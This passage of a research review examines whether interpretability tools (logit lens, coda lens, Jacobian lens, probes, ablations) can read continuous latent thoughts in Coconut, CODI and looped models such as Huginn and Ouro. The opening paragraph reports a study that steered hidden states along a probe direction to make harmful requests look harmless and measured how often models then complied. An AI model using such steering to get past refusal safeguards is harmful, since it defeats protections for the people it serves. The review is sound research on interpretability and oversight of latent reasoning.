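Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reach a much more negative conclusion, that Coconut's thoughts are uninterpretable placeholders. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, then gave the models harmful requests. They used a linear probe to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and pushed hidden states along it just far enough for the probe to classify them as harmless. The models complied in 12 to 58% of cases when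 the researchers changed the written reasoning, and in 0 to 10% when they changed the thoughts.

In another test, they swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75% of the answers, and swapping thoughts changed 8 to 23%. Swapping thoughts never lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 points.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the thoughts, because written reasoning often states its conclusion and the model can copy the wrong answer from it. The models had also learned to produce thoughts on ProntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's smaller models didn't need them, and that training gave the models no incentive to put reasoning about exam questions into the thoughts. Another possible explanation is that the swapped vectors were too similar for the swap to change much. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026)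 found that Coconut's vectors for different questions become nearly identical after two steps.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the thoughts of Llama 3 8B alongside the model's input vectors for words. The thoughts lay far from the word vectors, and they took this as evidence that thoughts are hard to interpret. But the logit lens uses the unembedding, which in this model is a separate matrix from the table of input vectors, so a hidden state can decode to a word and still be far from that word's input vector. The same distance appeared without Coconut training, so the training can't have caused it.

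### Which vectors matter?

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes early vectors as critical, based on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the effect it reports is weaker than that suggests. Removing all six vectors changed 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. The first vector therefore accounts for 2.0 percentage points, barely more than the 1.8 it would contribute if all six mattered equally.

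Replacing all the vectors with those from another problem changed only 2.5% of the answers, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues got larger effects, up to 24.1%, by pushing a vector in a direction chosen to make the correct answer more likely. This shows that an early vector can affect the answer, but not that it normally carries the reasoning.

They also fitted a linear map from the thoughts to the hidden states of written reasoning steps, using 1,000 GSM8k problems. The mapped thoughts matched the written states much better than the unmapped thoughts did. However, the thoughts and the written states both depend on the same question. A fairer test would compare this map with one fitted on the question's hidden states, which might predict the written states just as well.

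*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested the effect of individual thoughts in Coconut and CODI, on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers set one thought to zero and let the model recompute everything after it. On GSM8k, this changed 10 to 20% or more of answers in several models, and the middle thoughts often mattered most. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Stronger base models were less sensitive. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives, which could exaggerate the effects, but five other kinds of replacement gave a similar pattern across steps in the CODI version of Llama.

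To see how influence spreads, the researchers set thought t to zero, closed the reasoning at a later thought s, and measured how much the predicted answer had changed:

W(t, s) = average KL(normal prediction at s ‖ prediction at s after zeroing t)

In written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence passed between neighbouring steps. Continuous thoughts more often influenced thoughts that weren't their neighbours, and in Coconut an early thought often had its main effect directly on the last one. Someone who reads the thoughts in order with a lens may therefore see a chain of steps that doesn't match how the model combines them.

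The choice of tool also affected when a model seemed to settle on an answer. On yes-or-no questions, the model's answer probabilities favoured one answer from the first thoughts onwards, but a probe found support for both answers until the last thought.

### Do the findings conflict?

| Task | Change to the thoughts | Base models | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProsQA and ProntoQA | average vectors | GPT-2, Llama 1B | accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points |
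| GSM8k-Aug | average vectors | GPT-2, Llama 1B | accuracy falls by 5.8 to 31.5 points |
| GSM8k | one thought set to zero | GPT-2, Llama 1B, Qwen3 4B | 10 to 20% of answers or more change in several models |
| CommonsenseQA | one thought set to zero | the same three | mostly under 10% of answers change |
| MMLU | thoughts from another question | four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 8 to 23% of answers change |

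Most of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Thoughts matter most in arithmetic and hardly at all in the logic puzzles. The base model matters too, since a stronger one can work out more from the question alone. Thoughts can still help larger models, though. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* trains its vectors differently, and removing them at test time lowered its eight-billion-parameter model's score by 6.5 points.

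Setting a single thought to zero usually changed more answers in Coconut than in CODI, but averaging all six thoughts hurt CODI more. The type of intervention explains this apparent contradiction. CODI may keep copies of a value in several thoughts, as Liang and Pan's small models did, so losing one would do little harm.

### When a readout counts as evidence

Whether a lens has succeeded or failed on a vector depends on whether the model uses that vector:

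| | Replacing the vector changes the answer | Replacing it changes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lens shows a relevant result | the lens may be reading what the model uses | the model may have computed the result from the question anyway |
| The lens shows nothing relevant | the lens has missed something | this is no evidence against the lens |

Coconut's results on ProsQA belong in the right-hand column. We can't use them to judge whether training on text keeps continuous thoughts readable, because the model doesn't need those thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend checking whether a model needs its latent reasoning before interpreting it. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) makes the same recommendation for models that reason about images with continuous tokens, after finding that most of the improvement remained when the tokens' content was corrupted or replaced.

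Even in the left-hand column, the lens may be decoding the wrong vector. It reads the last hidden state, which is used only as the next input. Later positions draw on keys and values, vectors that each layer computes and stores for every position. *SCIT* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the hidden state, the keys or the values carry the effect on the answer.

On arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify solutions in the thoughts of Coconut on Llama up to 49 points less often than in those of the GPT-2 version. But replacing the thoughts with average vectors lowered the Llama model's accuracy only from 35.7% to 29.9%, so it probably computes most of its answers without them. The thoughts may therefore contain little reasoning to find, and the lower rate may not mean that the lens fails on a different base model.

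## What changes when continuous thoughts are trained from scratch?

Nearly all the Coconut and CODI models discussed so far began as pretrained text models. If their thoughts are readable because of that pretraining, a network without it should produce thoughts that the logit lens can't decode. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach come closest to testing this in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They compared three ways of producing continuous thoughts and looked for signs that a single vector held several possible next steps the model hadn't yet chosen between. They found such signs only in models trained from scratch.

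### Three ways to produce a continuous thought

The simplest way requires no training. A language model normally picks one word and feeds that word's input vector back in. A method called Soft Thinking feeds back an average of many words' vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

e(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this on three text models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and compared the hidden states from each mixture with those from its most likely word alone. They were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. One reason is that the models were usually confident, so most mixtures were already close to a single word. But mixtures with equal weights also collapsed towards one word.

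For the second way, they fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut's staged training on the ProsQA logic puzzles.

The third way is to start from random weights and train only on ProsQA. It follows a recipe from *Reasoning by Superposition*, by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built Ouro. The main model has two layers and a vocabulary of 40 symbols, with one token for each entity in a puzzle.

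### One puzzle under the logit lens

A ProsQA puzzle is a search through a graph, in which every fact is an arrow from one entity to another. In the earlier example, the correct path runs from Tom to bompus, wumpus and zhorpus. Suppose that Tom is also a lorpus and that every bompus is also a rempus, and that neither of these leads to the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each thought and sorted the entities into four groups:

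| Thought | Correct next entity | Wrong neighbours | Final answer | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | bompus | lorpus | zhorpus | all the rest |
| 2 | wumpus | rempus | zhorpus | all the rest |

A model that follows one path should favour the correct next entity at each step. If it tracks several candidates, the wrong neighbours should also get a noticeable share. A model that has already computed the answer may show zhorpus from the start.

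In fine-tuned Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first thought, whereas a GPT-2 that wrote out its steps moved from one correct entity to the next. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next entity had the largest share at intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share.

So the lens still worked on the model that had never been trained on ordinary text. It decoded a different kind of content, closer to step-by-step reasoning than anything it decoded from the fine-tuned GPT-2.

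Zhu and colleagues had already found similar evidence in their own two-layer model. They took the dot product of each thought with every entity's input vector, which is close to what the logit lens computes when a model uses the same vectors for input and output. Entities that the search could have reached by that step scored higher than the others, and those it had just reached scored highest. The model solved nearly all the puzzles. Models that wrote out their steps solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve.

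### Removing the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also measured accuracy with and without the thoughts:

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve layers, from scratch | 61.6% | 63.0% |

The two-layer model clearly depends on its thoughts, but the drop to 13.8% accuracy when they are removed is misleading. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model must often name something that isn't an option or systematically prefer the wrong one. The training recipe suggests that this happens because the model learns to name a different entity depending on how many thoughts it has produced, so removing them all also removes its cue for what to name. Swapping in the same number of thoughts from another puzzle would keep the cue and test only the content.

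When the team compared the probabilities of the two options directly, GPT-2 scored 99.0% even without thoughts. In the other test, GPT-2 solved 17 of the 500 puzzles only with thoughts. On these, the lens gave about 70% of the entities' probability to the "others" group and only 25 to 35% to the final answer. This might be a real failure of the lens, since the thoughts seem to matter on these puzzles. It could also be noise, because there are only 17 of them and they were selected by their results.

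### Deeper models find shortcuts without any text

The twelve-layer model has as many layers as GPT-2 and equally long hidden states, so it is a fairer comparison than the two-layer one. In the run above, it didn't benefit from its thoughts either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds per depth. They also trained a second set of models in which the deeper ones were narrower, to keep the number of parameters at about 15 million. The averages, with and without thoughts, were:

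| Layers | Same width | Same number of parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.0% / 30.9% | 96.0% / 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% / 33.2% | 91.8% / 39.7% |
| 8 | 83.4% / 67.9% | 81.6% / 73.2% |
| 12 | 71.7% / 54.4% | 72.4% / 70.0% |

The paper concludes that greater depth does not lead to shortcuts, but its appendix describes a shortcut pattern that depends on depth. The averages fit the appendix better, although the twelve-layer results without thoughts varied a lot between seeds (a standard deviation of 23.4 points at full width). The lens results also fit the appendix. On three-step puzzles, the final answer appeared early in the eight- and twelve-layer models, with no sign of the intermediate steps, much as in the fine-tuned GPT-2.

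Width also matters. Two-layer models with 64 or fewer numbers per hidden state gained less than three points from their thoughts, while those with 256 gained 48 points. All of these models started from random weights and learned from the same puzzles, so whether their thoughts contained any reasoning depended on the network's shape. Thoughts that don't originate in text therefore won't necessarily hold several candidates in one vector.

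### Does text pretraining make a model commit?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that pretraining on text teaches a model to settle on one word in its last layers. Coconut's thoughts are last-layer states, so any alternatives would be lost before the model could use them.

Their main test uses entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In one experiment, Pythia-1B was given equal mixtures of randomly chosen words, and the logit lens was applied at every layer. The entropy of the lens's output fell sharply in the final layers. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum at every layer. In checkpoints from Pythia's training, the final-layer entropy fell gradually as the model saw more text.

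This comparison doesn't show that the random copy preserved the mixture. If a model kept three words equally likely and ruled out all others, the entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The maximum for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is 15.6 bits, when every token is equally likely. An untrained network produces entropy close to this maximum for almost any input, including a single ordinary word.

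Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, used a better measure. He mixed the input vectors of two words with weights w and 1 − w, and calculated how far the resulting hidden state h(w) lay along the line between the states for the two pure words:

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

A network that preserves the mixture has α(w) = w. Backour turned the average error into a score that is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a sudden switch from one word to the other at w = 0.5. At the final layer, eight trained Qwen and Gemma models scored between 0.13 and 0.63, and copies with random weights scored between 0.57 and 0.82. Every trained model scored lower than its own random copies, and the gap generally grew with model size. The architecture therefore causes some of the distortion, and training adds much more.

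In one of his examples, an input made of half "blood" and a quarter each of "grass" and "sky" should make a model answer "red" half the time, but the models gave "red" a probability of 99.5%.

Backour also found a cause of collapse that would remain even if the layers preserved mixtures perfectly. When a model turns its scores into probabilities and feeds the new mixture back in, small imbalances can grow. Let u be the difference between the two words' weights, so that a 60/40 mixture has u = 0.2. If neither word has an overall advantage, then

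uₜ₊₁ = tanh(L uₜ / 2)

where L measures how differently the two words make the model continue. With L = 4, a 60/40 mixture becomes roughly 69/31, then 82/18, then 93/7. Below L = 2 the opposite happens, and every mixture drifts towards 50/50, so the model forgets which word was ahead. In the two models he measured, L was mostly above 2. This explains why Soft Thinking loses its alternatives, but not why fine-tuned Coconut does, because Coconut feeds back the hidden state without first converting it to probabilities.

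Neither study includes a network that learned something other than text. Comparing a trained model with a random one shows the effect of learning in general, and any network that has learned to give definite answers might distort mixtures. Backour acknowledges that he can't tell from his random copies which part of training is responsible.

The models trained from scratch are also a problem for the explanation. Their training also rewards predicting a single correct token, yet the two-layer ones still kept several candidates. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained some of these models on written steps first, and the models' continuous thoughts looked much the same, with slightly more weight on the correct entity. The researchers conclude that next-token training can't be the only cause of the collapse. But those written steps used the same 40 symbols, and learning them is very different from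 learning English.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Aswal and colleagues suggest that heavier pretraining on text may be why Coconut's thoughts influence Llama 3.2 1B less than they influence GPT-2. But the thoughts in their CODI version of Llama still influenced the model strongly, so the training method matters too. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) decoded a language model that reasons in its hidden states and found that probability spread over several answers before the model settled on one.

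For GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's simpler explanation may be enough: the first thought shows an answer that the model already knows.

### The loss made these thoughts decodable

The recipe for training from scratch also differs from Coconut's usual training in a way that directly favours the logit lens. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, write out the loss. After c thoughts, the model produces the next vector t, and the unembedding turns it into a score for every entity, ξ = t W_U. The loss is

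ℓ = −log( exp(ξₚ) / Σᵥ exp(ξᵥ) )

where p is the next entity on the correct path and v runs over all entities. Each new thought must therefore name an entity through the unembedding before it becomes an input for later ones. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied no loss at the positions of the thoughts. It is no surprise that the lens can read vectors that the model learned to produce for the unembedding.

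The same loss may explain the several candidates. Zhu and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer model, in which a number μ controls how strongly a thought attends to facts about entities it has already reached. During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d − F(μ)

Here d is the number of arrows that lead from those entities to the correct next one, and F(μ) is the average of this number over the model's predictions. A larger μ makes the model favour entities with many incoming arrows. If the correct entity doesn't have the most incoming arrows, too large a μ leads to confident mistakes, so μ stops growing and several entities keep similar weights. In the paper's experiment, a stand-in for μ levelled off after about 125 passes through the data.

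This account depends on the loss and on the model being unable to tell which branch is right. It also assumes that μ starts at zero, but not that the network has never seen text. A pretrained model might therefore learn the same behaviour if it were trained with the same loss and couldn't guess the answer.

Continuous thoughts may not need step-by-step targets to carry intermediate results. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained Coconut-style models without showing them any steps. One of them had to answer from its thoughts alone, and interventions showed that those thoughts carried intermediate values that later steps reused. This result doesn't show whether the unembedding can decode the thought vectors.

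### An experiment that would isolate origin

Dilgren and Wiegreffe name training from scratch as the key difference between their fine-tuned models and the two-layer model that searched several paths. But other things changed along with it:

| Comparison | What varies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 and two layers from scratch | starting weights, size, vocabulary, loss | only the small model needs its thoughts |
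| Fine-tuned GPT-2 and twelve layers from scratch | starting weights, vocabulary, loss | weak or inconsistent need for thoughts in both |
| From scratch, with and without written steps first | earlier training on written steps | several candidates in both |
| Two and twelve layers from scratch | depth and number of parameters | the deeper model often finds a shortcut |
| Pythia-1B and its random copy | all learning | lower final-layer entropy after training |

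None of these comparisons changes only whether the network first learned from ordinary text. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Build three copies of a four-layer network, since models of that depth used their thoughts when trained from scratch. Pretrain one on ordinary text and one on sequences that aren't language, and leave the third with random weights.
2. Add the same entity tokens to all three, with new random vectors, so that no copy has an advantage in naming them.
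3. Train all three on the same puzzles with the same loss, using several random seeds. Repeat this with a loss that never applies the unembedding to a thought.
4. Swap thoughts between puzzles to check that the answers depend on them.
5. Apply the logit lens, then fit a new probe on each copy.

If text pretraining makes models commit to a candidate, the copy pretrained on text should keep fewer candidates than the other two, whichever tool is used. If text pretraining makes thoughts readable, the lens should work best on that copy, while the refitted probes should work equally well on all three. The second loss matters most for this question because it removes the training pressure that may have made the two-layer model readable. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment or independently repeated the three-way comparison.

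## Can the tools read language models pretrained to reason in loops?

Huginn and Ouro learned from ordinary text, so they can answer ordinary questions, unlike the small networks that learned only logic puzzles from scratch. Most other looped language models resemble one of these two, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026). Huginn and Ouro differ in what happens between repetitions, and this affects where the tools work.

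### Two ways to build a loop

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. Its two entry layers, P, turn the text into a vector e for each token. A four-layer block, R, then updates a separate state that starts out as random noise:

s₀ = noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

Geiping and colleagues fed e into the block again at every repetition so that the loop would settle on the same state from any starting point. Two exit layers, C, then process the last state, and the unembedding turns the result into scores for the next word. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Training computes the loss only on the final output and backpropagates it through only the last eight repetitions.

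Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers. Its larger version, with 2.6 billion parameters, sends each token through all 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Zhu and colleagues, the team that built Ouro, made this version by duplicating the 24 layers of a partly trained smaller one. The text enters only once, and each later pass starts from the state that the previous pass left behind. The loss for one token is

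L = Σₜ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting the next word if the model stops after pass t, and pₜ is the probability that a small "exit gate" assigns to stopping there. H(p) is the entropy of these probabilities. Without it, the gate tends to put all its weight on the last pass, and the earlier passes would no longer learn to predict anything.

Applying the unembedding after any Ouro pass therefore repeats what the model did in training. In Huginn, the exit layers always come between the block and the unembedding, so the unembedding was never trained to decode the block's states directly.

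### The same Huginn state under two lenses

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's states in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first runs a state through the model's own exit layers:

CodaLens(s) = norm(C(norm(s))) W_U

Neither lens needs fitting. The team gave Huginn arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to reply with the answer alone. They ran the block 16 times and decoded the state at the last token after every layer. These are examples of the top five tokens:

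| Layer of the block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 problems. With the logit lens, digits and minus signs made up a large share of the top tokens from the first three layers but almost none from the fourth. With the coda lens, they made up nearly all the top tokens from the fourth layer and virtually none from the first two. Someone who had tried only the logit lens on the fourth layer would have concluded that the state contained nothing about arithmetic.

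The coda lens probably fails on the early layers because the exit layers received only the fourth layer's output in training. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer looks different because its output feeds both the exit layers and the next repetition. But the digits the coda lens finds there are somewhat ambiguous evidence. The exit layers are two full transformer layers that learned to help produce answers, so they may do part of the calculation themselves.

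### Does Huginn work in steps?

To look for step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues tracked the intermediate result and the final answer of arithmetic problems through the repetitions. In 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If Huginn first multiplies and then adds, 6 should rise towards the top of each lens's ranking before 7 does. The team used 67 problems that the model had answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. They applied the logit lens to the block's third layer and the coda lens to its fourth, where each had worked best.

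The intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in rank in the first few repetitions, with the answer generally ranked higher. In most problems the order switched at around the sixth repetition. Lu and colleagues think this might mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but they found no clear sign of one step following the other.

For comparison, they also tracked the word "the", but this is a weak baseline because any digit is more likely than "the" when the model is about to give a number. A digit that plays no part in the problem, such as 4 in the example, would be a better baseline. If 4 rose as fast as 6, the rise of 6 would show only that the model expects a number.

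The steps may also be missing because Huginn is poor at arithmetic, answering only 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly. Restricting the analysis to correct answers helps, but a model that picks a digit at random is right about one time in ten, so some of the 67 answers may be guesses that involved no calculation. More repetitions don't improve accuracy much. When Lu and colleagues suppressed written reasoning on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, Huginn's accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, and then levelled off. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking.

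A looped model that can do its task may look quite different. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links through a permutation, in which every item points to another. The main version applies a four-layer block eight times. In models that solved the task perfectly, linear probes could decode the items along the chain in order. The same probes stayed within 0.008 of chance on an untrained copy, so the order came from training. However, the probes were refitted using known labels, and the models learned only this task.

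### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a newer tool, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced for ordinary transformers. It estimates how a small change in a hidden state would, on average, change the model's present and future output:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(J h)

Here h_t is the state at position t in some middle layer, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. In a single prompt, the derivative reflects both a state's general tendency to make the model say "Italy" and how the model uses that state in that particular sentence. Averaging isolates the general tendency. Unlike the tuned lens, J is not fitted to imitate the final output, so the method does not favor showing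 the answer early. J also gives every word a direction in the hidden state, which researchers can add or remove to test whether the model uses it. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. J is a refitted tool because researchers must estimate it anew from each model's own derivatives.

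### Ouro is easiest to read between passes

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied this lens to Ouro and Huginn. They treated each application of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68 when its block runs 16 times. They compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

The plain logit lens is almost enough to decode the state at the end of an Ouro pass. Its output differs from the model's final output by a KL divergence of 1.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) after the first pass, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. After the third pass, the top word already matches the final one for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of the fourth pass, however, the divergence is 0.8 nats and the top word matches for only 71% of tokens. The state after the third pass is easier to decode, even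 though it is 48 layers from the output rather than one, because training applied the unembedding to it and not to the later state.

At these points, the lens shows the next word the model would predict if it stopped there. This helps show when an answer settles, but it can mislead someone who checks too early. Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro model whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing. Its answers on the second and fourth passes matched for only 361 pairs. They see this as evidence that the model revises its decision as it goes. But two random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so 361 matches suggests a systematic reversal. A general shift from "yes" to "no" between passes could produce this without the model reconsidering individual pairs.

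Concepts that the model uses but doesn't output are more likely to appear in the middle of a pass, where Wang and Reid needed the Jacobian lens. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the middle layers of the first pass. In the second pass it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remained for the next two passes. For an easier question about the city with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first pass. For 47 + 38, the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth pass.

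"Italy" is present in the second pass and in the third, but J does not carry it from one to the other. Wang and Reid took a state that contained the concept, mapped it forward, and checked whether "Italy" was still recoverable at the other end:

| Mapping | Layers apart | Overall match (cosine) | "Italy" recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
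| Ouro, middle of a pass to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Distance alone can't explain the failure, because the mapping in Qwen has a worse overall match and still preserves the concept. Wang and Reid propose that each pass turns its conclusions into a state resembling a word prediction, and the next pass re-encodes them nonlinearly. They say the concept is destroyed at the boundary between passes, but the experiment tracks only one concept and supports only the narrower claim that an average linear map can't preserve it across that boundary. Some information does keep its direction from pass to pass. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) fitted a linear probe for answer quality on Ouro's last pass, and it also worked on the first.

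Interventions support the idea that later passes rebuild what they need. In each trial, Wang and Reid replaced the direction for one concept with that for another, such as a different country, and checked whether the model's answer changed to fit:

| Model | Where they replaced the concept | Answers that changed as predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro | passes 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
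| Ouro | pass 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | pass 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | pass 4 only | 25% |

Failed edits to the second pass had usually worked at first. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place. Edits to the fourth pass failed because the original answer was already in first place and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11.

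### Huginn's moving window

In Huginn, the Jacobian lens works only within about two repetitions of its target, the point to which J maps the state. Wang and Reid estimated lenses with different targets and applied them all to the same run of the model. The prompt was "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is":

| Target of the lens | Repetitions where "Tokyo" ranks first |
| --- | --- |
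| end of repetition 4 | 2–3 |
| end of repetition 8 | 7 |
| end of repetition 12 | 10–11 |
| end of the exit layers | 14–15 |

The other lenses show "Tokyo" from the second or third repetition onwards, whereas the last lens alone would suggest that Huginn finds the answer just before it responds. If the model typically finishes a short calculation this early, Lu and colleagues' curves for the arithmetic experiment may be too coarse to show which number came first, because they have only one point per repetition.

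Huginn's block evidently keeps recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than storing it, and retains little for more than two repetitions. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the prompt from the eighth repetition, the answers to their test prompts fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to around 40,000, which is chance level. In another test, they switched to the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when they switched at repetition 12 of 16.

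Edits have the same short range. Replacing a concept in the layers just before the final target changed 13% of Huginn's answers as predicted, and replacing it in earlier layers as well gave exactly the same result. Replacing it only in the preceding group of layers changed 3%. Huginn's rates are low partly because it answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 66% for Ouro.

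The plain logit lens works a little at every depth in Huginn. Its top word matches the next token at 15 to 25% of positions throughout the loop, compared with at most 9% in the middle layers of Qwen. Wang and Reid attribute this to training with a random number of repetitions, which meant that a state from almost any depth might have to produce the output. However, that state always went through the exit layers first, so their explanation is incomplete.

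Their result is also in tension with Lu and colleagues' finding about the fourth layer. Wang and Reid found that the probability the logit lens gives to the next token peaked at that layer, where Lu and colleagues got nonsense. One team used chat prompts and averaged over all positions, while the other used arithmetic and looked only at the last token. It isn't clear which difference matters, but a layer that seems unreadable on one task may be the most readable on another.

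### A failed lens or an empty state?

Wang and Reid first tried a single set of lenses that mapped every layer to the model's final layer, as one would for an ordinary transformer. On Ouro, these lenses showed only punctuation in the first three passes, because J averages effects over prompts and opposite effects cancel. For example, if a small change to an early state moves the output up by 1 in half of all prompts and down by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Over many layers, the effect of a change depends more and more on the prompt, so most of J cancels out. In Ouro, the typical size of J falls from about 1.3–1.5 near the target to 0.13–0.3 more than one pass away.

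The solution was a family of lenses with nearer targets, one at the end of each Ouro pass and eventually one at the end of each Huginn repetition. Wang and Reid estimated separate lenses for Huginn's repetitions 8 and 12. Because Huginn applies the same block each time, these lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when compared at layers equally far from their targets, but 0.43 when the layers were out of step by one repetition. Researchers could therefore estimate a lens for one repetition and reuse it unchanged on the others. Ouro's lenses are less similar, with an average cosine of 0.885 between passes.

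Even a family of lenses can give misleading results if the targets are unevenly spaced. With only four targets, Huginn's later layers tended to lie closer to a target than its early ones, so concepts seemed to accumulate through the loop, and 32 of the 67 layers appeared to contain none. After Wang and Reid added a target at every repetition, no layer was empty and the upward trend through the middle of the loop disappeared. In Ouro, the early layers of each pass still looked nearly empty when Wang and Reid compared layers at equal distances from the target, so the lack of readable concepts there is probably real.

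Some failures come from the software. Huginn's standard code can run all its repetitions without tracking derivatives, which makes J exactly zero with no error message. A recording tool written for ordinary transformers may keep only the last of several passes through the same layer. To catch such problems, Wang and Reid checked that the derivatives were nonzero at every repetition and that their unrolled version reproduced the model's output exactly.

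Interventions can produce false negatives too. Removing the direction for one important concept from Ouro's second pass left all 42 answers correct, which suggested that the pass didn't matter. But when Wang and Reid removed the ten word directions that best reconstructed each state in that pass, only 6 answers stayed correct. Removing ten random word directions at every pass they tested left 37 correct, so deleting ten directions doesn't explain the damage by itself. Later passes can apparently restore one missing concept, but not ten.

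J contains only effects on the output, so the lens misses any information the model holds without using, and adding more lenses can't fix this. When Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words, the lens found an average of 0.7 words in Qwen, 2.4 in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn. A second way of counting, based on the same word directions, at least doubled these numbers, so they reflect how much the method can detect rather than how much the models remember. The lens could also miss a plan that a model would act on only much later, because the plan might not yet affect the output.

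Further training on text did not change the lens results much. Wang and Reid repeated the analysis on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version fine-tuned on about 8.3 million worked examples, and estimated new lenses for it. Replacing a concept in passes 2 to 4 changed 35% of its answers, compared with 38% before fine-tuning. They did not report whether the old lenses also work on the fine-tuned model.

### No sparse autoencoders yet

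Nobody seems to have fitted an SAE to a looped language model. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such models, and the earlier work it cites relies mainly on lenses and on measurements of how the states settle.

The closest method to an SAE is Wang and Reid's second way of counting concepts. It also rebuilds a hidden state from a few directions, but takes them from the Jacobian lens, which has one for each word in the vocabulary. It picks the direction that best matches the state, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this up to 50 times. The chosen directions explained 21.5% of the variance in Ouro, 10.2% in Huginn and 4.3% in Qwen.

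These figures are far below the 68% that Kissane and colleagues' SAE explained on Mistral-7B, though massive activations could distort the comparison. Much of the remaining variance may come from features that don't correspond to any single word, and an SAE might still find them.

Anyone who fits an SAE will have to decide whether a single one can work for every pass. Huginn is the more promising case because its Jacobian lenses barely change between repetitions. That similarity shows that the block has the same average effect each time, but not that the same features are active. The direct test would be to fit an SAE on one repetition and apply it unchanged to the rest.

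## Do architecture and intermediate supervision matter more than origin?

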